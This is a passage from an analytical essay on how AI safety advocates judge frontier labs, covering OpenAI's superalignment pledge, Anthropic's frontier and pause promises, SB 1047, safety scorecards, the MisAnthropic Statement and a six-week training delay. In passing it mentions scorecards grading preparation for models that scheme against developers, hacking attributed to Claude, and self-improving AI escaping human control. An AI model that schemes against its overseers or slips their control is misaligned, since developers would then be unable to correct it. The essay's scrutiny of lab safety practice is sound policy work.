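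Supporters of praise can fairly say that a numerical public pledge gave reporters and senators something to ask about. They can also point out that Leike soon joined Anthropic, which is how the race to the top should work. But losing him does not seem to have made OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, keener to compete for safety researchers. Altman told the *New Yorker* that he did not feel in tune with much of traditional AI safety work. Tech Brew reported that he promised only that OpenAI would keep running safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

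### Anthropic's unwritten promise

OpenAI had at least published its pledge. Many advocates also believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier, meaning it would not release a model more capable than any already on the market, but the RSP contains no such promise.

The belief rested partly on how Anthropic had handled the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022, kept for research, and began releasing only after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic explained this decision and said that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but it made no commitment about future models.

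People who had talked to Amodei remembered a firmer commitment. Moskovitz, the early investor, said Amodei had told him that Anthropic was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen, who had discussed the matter with Amodei in October 2022, similarly understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but would let other companies release theirs first. But a fundraising document for potential investors, which TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, described plans for a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day.

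In October 2023 Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper for a Georgetown University think tank that presented Anthropic's delay of Claude as a costly sign of good intentions and contrasted it with the rush after ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the paper was harmful to OpenAI and, according to press reports, tried to get her off the board. Praise for one lab did bother its rival, as the race to the top predicts, but Altman responded by targeting the person who gave it.

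In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat its competitors on most of the usual benchmarks. Whether this broke the promise depends on how one interprets "meaningfully". The margins were modest, and Anthropic's main comparison was with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. Later releases are harder to defend. In October 2024, Anthropic became the first leading lab to offer a model that could operate a computer by itself, which is a new capability under any interpretation.

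Whether Amodei broke a commitment or his listeners heard more than he said cannot be determined from private recollections. Praise for the 2022 delay was still accurate, because the delay happened. But it was a mistake to treat the delay as a policy and to recommend the company to engineers and donors partly on that basis. Anthropic had no published promise to amend when it changed course, so it never had to explain the change.

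### The letters on SB 1047

Christiano and Hubinger had expected voluntary policies to prepare the way for laws. The first serious test of that expectation was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, follow them and take responsibility for catastrophes. It would also have let the state sue a developer over inadequate precautions without waiting for someone to be hurt.

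In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if certain changes were made. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should let companies choose their own and hold them liable if a catastrophe followed. Its main requests were:

- to limit enforcement before any harm to cases where a company had no safety plan, failed to carry it out or lied about it, or where a catastrophe was imminent;
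- to count the quality of the plan when a court judged whether the company had taken reasonable care;
- to drop a proposed new state agency for frontier models;
- to drop a rule that cloud providers must check the identity of customers buying large amounts of computing power.

The legislature granted much of this in August. It dropped the new agency and barred fines before any harm occurred unless a threat was imminent, though the state could still ask a court to intervene. It kept the rule for cloud providers. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said he was not certain. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill the same week. Newsom vetoed it in September.

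The advocates who thanked Anthropic compared it with OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all opposed the bill, while Anthropic told the governor that the bill was probably worth having. Those who felt betrayed judged Anthropic against its earlier claim that the RSP was a step towards regulation. When a law became a real possibility, Anthropic asked the state to give up most of its power to act before a disaster, and it still did not plainly endorse the amended bill after getting much of what it wanted.

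Both judgments are reasonable, and because of the veto nobody can know whether a warmer letter would have mattered. SB 53, passed a year later with Anthropic's endorsement, is more informative. It resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, in that companies write their own safety plans and the state punishes companies that misrepresent or ignore their plans, but it leaves out new liability for catastrophes. Christiano was right that voluntary policies would give legislators a text to work from, and Campos was right that labs would lobby for a weaker law.

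### A definition that never came

Anthropic's clearest success with the RSP also led to another dispute. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological weapons, so it released the model under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, including automated filters for dangerous requests. The 2023 policy had worked roughly as its supporters hoped.

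But in that policy, Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, before training an ASL-3 model. Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had dropped this promise. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention the removal, though a marked-up copy of the policy did. Anthropic later added that its current policy specified which abilities would require ASL-4 protection. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning of those abilities, and that these tests were still missing.

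He acknowledged that Anthropic seemed to be keeping most of its commitments. One reader thought the article should have made very clear that every other company was far worse.

### Scorecards

That reader wanted a comparison, and scorecards provide one by grading several labs on the same list of practices. A lab can get credit for one practice and fail the rest. Soares did this informally in 2023, and several groups have since done it in much more detail.

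*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept its promises. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a company might keep a promise without publishing any evidence of it, particularly on security. The scores also depend on which promises were counted. OpenAI's failure to deliver on its superalignment pledge did not lower its score, because that pledge was not among the White House commitments.

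AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman ran until September 2025, focused on extreme risks, such as models that scheme against their developers. He weighted the criteria by importance and by how much they revealed about a company, and told readers that he stood by his written comments more than his scores. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Campos works, grades only the published frameworks. Its ratings are those by Stelling and colleagues described above. The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. Seven outside experts grade nine companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators ranging from safety tests to the treatment of whistleblowers.

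| Company | Testing for dangerous abilities (Stein-Perlman, 2025) | Preparing for scheming models (Stein-Perlman, 2025) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 4% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 34% | 3% | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 29% | 8% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 6% | 2% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | 6% | 2% | 16% | F |

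The graders agree that Anthropic is the best of a poor group, but none of them is entirely neutral. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company it then ranked third. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause. All the graders rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a lab can raise its score by publishing good documents. One critic of AI Lab Watch thought its security scores were backwards for this reason, since Google has decades more experience protecting its systems than Anthropic or OpenAI.

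Opponents of praise make a more basic objection: ranking reckless companies makes the least reckless one look safe, even if it is taking a risk that no company should be allowed to take. The graders' main answer is to mark against a fixed standard, so that every company can fail. In the 2026 index, no company scored above D+ for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and Anthropic lost credit for weakening its promise to pause. David Krueger, an expert on the panel, called the companies' lack of credible plans "scandalous" in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute.

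Journalists seem to have understood that a company can rank first on safety and still do poorly. IEEE Spectrum headlined its article on the first index, in 2024, *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) singled out Anthropic as a company that talks about safety and still falls short. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with the broken commitments and only later mentioned Anthropic's first place, along with its C+. Three articles are a small sample, and they don't show what job candidates or legislators conclude. But they are better evidence than either camp had in 2023, and they suggest that a ranking need not reassure anyone if the marks are low enough.

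SaferAI also argues that comparing labs shows what is feasible. A company that adopted the best existing version of every practice would score 51%, almost three times the median. A lab can't easily call a precaution impractical when a competitor has already promised to take it.

Whether grades change behaviour is less clear. In the first index Anthropic got a C and every other company a D+ or worse, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind have improved since then, though the indicators have changed too. Between the last two editions Meta rose from a D to a D+ while OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C. The companies that improved were also preparing for new laws in Europe and America, which may explain more of the improvement than the grades do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a similar project, found that 74% of the companies it approached in 2024 agreed to report on their own transparency,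 but only 30% did in 2025, and seven of the nine companies graded in both years got lower scores. In 2026 xAI did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey, and its grade fell from a D to an F.

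## 2026: a dropped pledge, a public condemnation and a training delay

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its RSP, which dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind. Under the new version, the company could proceed and explain its reasons for doing so.

Anthropic thought the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and other labs had adopted policies like it. But Anthropic gave three reasons for changing course:

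- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not prove the risk was high, and longer laboratory trials were still ambiguous when more powerful models came out.
- **Politics.** Governments had turned to competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway in Washington.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research institute RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

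Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommended for the whole industry. Protection against theft by states became a recommendation. The company also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which it would grade itself, and a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts would have to review a report only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had removed a lot from the public version.

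In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund said their view had moved from negative to fairly positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Since 2023, Anthropic had also widened its escape clause so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without such safeguards. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used that clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic withdraw the promise openly. They also valued the risk reports because these would cover models used only inside the company.

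They still saw a loss. A real pause might have alarmed governments into acting, while admitting to high risk in a report would not have the same effect. Other labs might copy the weaker promises without copying the reports. And if Anthropic's problem was that stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, they thought it should be lobbying harder for rules that would bind everyone.

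The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, in *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, warned of a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives labs more reason to loosen them. This is the reverse of a race to the top. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and gave it no credit for candour.

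### What employees had said about the promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the RSP. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". He had been asking them about the earlier belief that the company would not push the frontier. Mowshowitz collected this and other testimony in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

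In 2023 a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied publicly that the conditions were "very clear" and said he was disappointed in such "exceedingly lazy takes". In 2026 he explained that he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, thought critics had taken Hubinger's reply out of context, but he agreed that many staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound more "ironclad" than they were, and said this deserved criticism. He also said that staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it.

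Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, accused Anthropic of using the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Opponents of praise had predicted the last of these uses in 2023. Thomas replied that Anthropic had hoped to get its commitments into law. He added that the experiment had at least shown, before any legislature adopted such thresholds, that fixing them years in advance works badly. Neither man could show what governments would have done without the RSP.

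Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the promise, which he thought was much better than breaking it silently. But he held the company responsible for breaking a promise that people had relied on, and thought it would now be harder for labs and governments to trust one another. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also thought people who break promises should face consequences, even when breaking them is the right decision.

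Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to say that it intended to do things, not that it was "committed" to them. He gave it credit for its recent stand against the Department of War, and said he had more hope for a stand that a lab takes now than for one it promises to take later. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt its own interests.

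If advocates had followed this rule in 2023, they would have praised Anthropic for its tests and security work and given it little credit for its promise to pause. Promises should still earn some credit, because Anthropic says the requirement to meet the ASL-3 standard made it build stronger safeguards. Labs would also have less reason to make promises that earned them no credit.

### Calvin's complaints and Amodei's sacrifices

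In October someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden many state laws on AI safety and let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, but critics thought the department would have to prove too much. Safety advocates were "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft as a translation of ideas the company had already published, but said the company would revise the part on state law.

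Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that some AI harms cannot be undone, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also worried that Congress would treat the draft as a starting point. A reputation for safety makes this worse, because legislators may assume the most safety-minded lab has asked for everything advocates want.

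Nathan Calvin, an advocate who scrutinises AI companies, then published a list of nine Anthropic actions that he thought conflicted with the company's image. Amodei replied at length. Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange, which went roughly as follows.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; $500 billion in deals for computing power; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for the industry to pace itself |
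| The new RSP; a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, blaming hacking by Claude on misconfiguration; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he took responsibility |

Amodei added his own list of steps that had helped safety but lost Anthropic money or political favour. He included its support for California's SB 53, which he said Anthropic had wanted to be stronger. He also listed its strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model, the clash with the Department of War, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought this list far outweighed Calvin's, but he welcomed the scrutiny and wrote that something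 would be wrong if nobody harshly criticised a company of Anthropic's size.

A lab's sacrifices are some evidence of its sincerity. Any lab can publish a roadmap, but a lab interested only in its image would not turn away customers or anger the government. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had made substantial sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced it to in several cases.

But a costly step is not necessarily useful. Giving away stock is expensive and does not by itself make any model safer. Protecting a model's weights from theft could prevent a catastrophe, but a lab might do it for purely commercial reasons, because the weights are its most valuable property. Outsiders also struggle to work out how much a step costs a lab. Anthropic's support for export controls, another item on Amodei's list, may annoy some of its suppliers, but the controls also hold back its Chinese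 competitors.

Amodei's comparison of the two lists is also flawed because his items show what Anthropic gave up, while several of Calvin's concern how quickly the company is making AI more dangerous. If AI that improves AI might escape human control, giving up sales in China doesn't make up for building it faster. Advocates would do better to ask first whether a step lowers risk, and then use what the lab gave up to judge whether it will stick to that step.

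### "Not a safe AI company"

By November Anthropic was, in Nolan's words, "losing allies that helped make it". On the 18th, the day before its shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories complained that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI despite having warned that people might lose control of such AI or that it might concentrate power in a few hands. They accused the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. They concluded that it was "not a safe AI company".

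Some of the charges are better supported than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" fits its dropped promise to define ASL-4 better than it fits the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained. The leaked bill gives the lobbying charge some support, though Anthropic had also backed SB 53 when regulation was unpopular.

The Center for AI Safety backed the statement but described its role in two ways. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said it had "joined" the coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026), published in the Center's newsletter, that the Center had led the effort, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories.

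Soares signed, as did Leahy, Elmore and two other leaders of the PauseAI movement. So did Nobel laureates, Fields medallists and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More surprisingly, so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but recognised the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is good for the world.

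The statement does not call for any law or pause, so people who want AI halted and people who want it accelerated could both sign it. A senator who reads it learns that many eminent people distrust Anthropic, but not what they want her to do.

Hendrycks also claimed that other groups agreed in private but were afraid to sign. Outsiders cannot check this, but many safety nonprofits hope for grants from people who own Anthropic stock, which would give them a reason to keep quiet just before the company went public.

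Three of the signatories had helped to grade Anthropic more favourably. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre lead the Future of Life Institute, whose index had placed the company first in July, and David Krueger sat on its panel of experts. The index had given Anthropic only a C+, so their signing the statement was consistent with that grade. But the statement doesn't compare Anthropic with other labs, so a reader could conclude that it is worse than xAI, which got a failing grade in the index.

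Elmore has defended singling out Anthropic. In *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed"), Elmore called it perhaps not the most evil AI company but the most insidious, because it has spread the idea that superintelligence will be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. On this view, a lab's good reputation is itself harmful, so the best-regarded lab deserves the most criticism.

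A reader of Mowshowitz's essay on the RSP had already objected to this kind of reasoning, distressed that the community punished Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than it punished OpenAI "for laughing at the idea of safety". If advocates criticize the lab that promised most more harshly than the others, other labs may conclude that they should promise less. Anthropic's defenders could also point to Amodei's October reply, where he repeated that the race to the top works best for a company at the frontier. This explains why Anthropic races, but it does not show that the good example outweighs the added speed.

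Soares, posting as So8res (2026), made a more precise criticism the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He was unsure whether a lab could justify building a technology that threatens everyone by claiming that it can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. But he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to "*change the circumstances*". He complained that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. In 2023 Soares had ranked Anthropic first but still given it a failing grade. Now he was judging it by its leaders' stated beliefs. Williams and Freund had reached a milder version of the same conclusion when they said Anthropic's logic required stronger lobbying.

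### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

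In February Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the RSP, had argued that a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its competitors. The delay was much smaller than the pause he had in mind, and Anthropic kept control over when it would end. Mowshowitz's test from the spring required an extended pause at significant cost, and six weeks may not be long enough to meet it. Still, the delay was an action rather than a promise, and Mowshowitz had said that such steps deserved more hope.

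Some commenters celebrated the announcement, while others suspected safety-washing. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, commended Anthropic. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay.

The 14-day wait could matter more, even though it sounds like the smaller concession. The forecasters estimated that, if Anthropic continued it, the wait would postpone one later milestone by about two weeks and another by about four. Unlike a training delay, which happens once, the wait would apply to every new model and interrupt the process in which each model helps build the next. However, Anthropic called it an experiment and could end it at any time.

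These estimates depend on a model of how AI research speeds up, which nobody can yet test against events. But they make the praise hard to misread, because a legislator who hears that a lab deserves thanks for a delay worth two or three days is unlikely to conclude that the danger has passed. The figures also give Anthropic a reason to keep the wait in place, which praise for the six weeks alone would not.

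The delay came 12 days after the MisAnthropic Statement, but the statement may not have prompted it. Amodei had already published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself, which Cimino mentioned in October when defending the draft bill. Pressure and the hope of praise may each have affected the delay's timing or details, but no public evidence separates their effects.

It is also unclear whether other labs will follow. Shaya Zarkesh, a former lab employee, has complained that labs deny each other credit. If they do, the race to the top becomes harder to sustain and to observe, because a lab that copies a rival's precaution will not say where it got the idea.

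The year's clearest case of rival labs acting together was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several labs signed with President Trump in September. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. METR had asked for outside checks in 2023, and Anthropic's new RSP required them only in rare cases. But the accord is voluntary, so any of the six could withdraw from it, as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.
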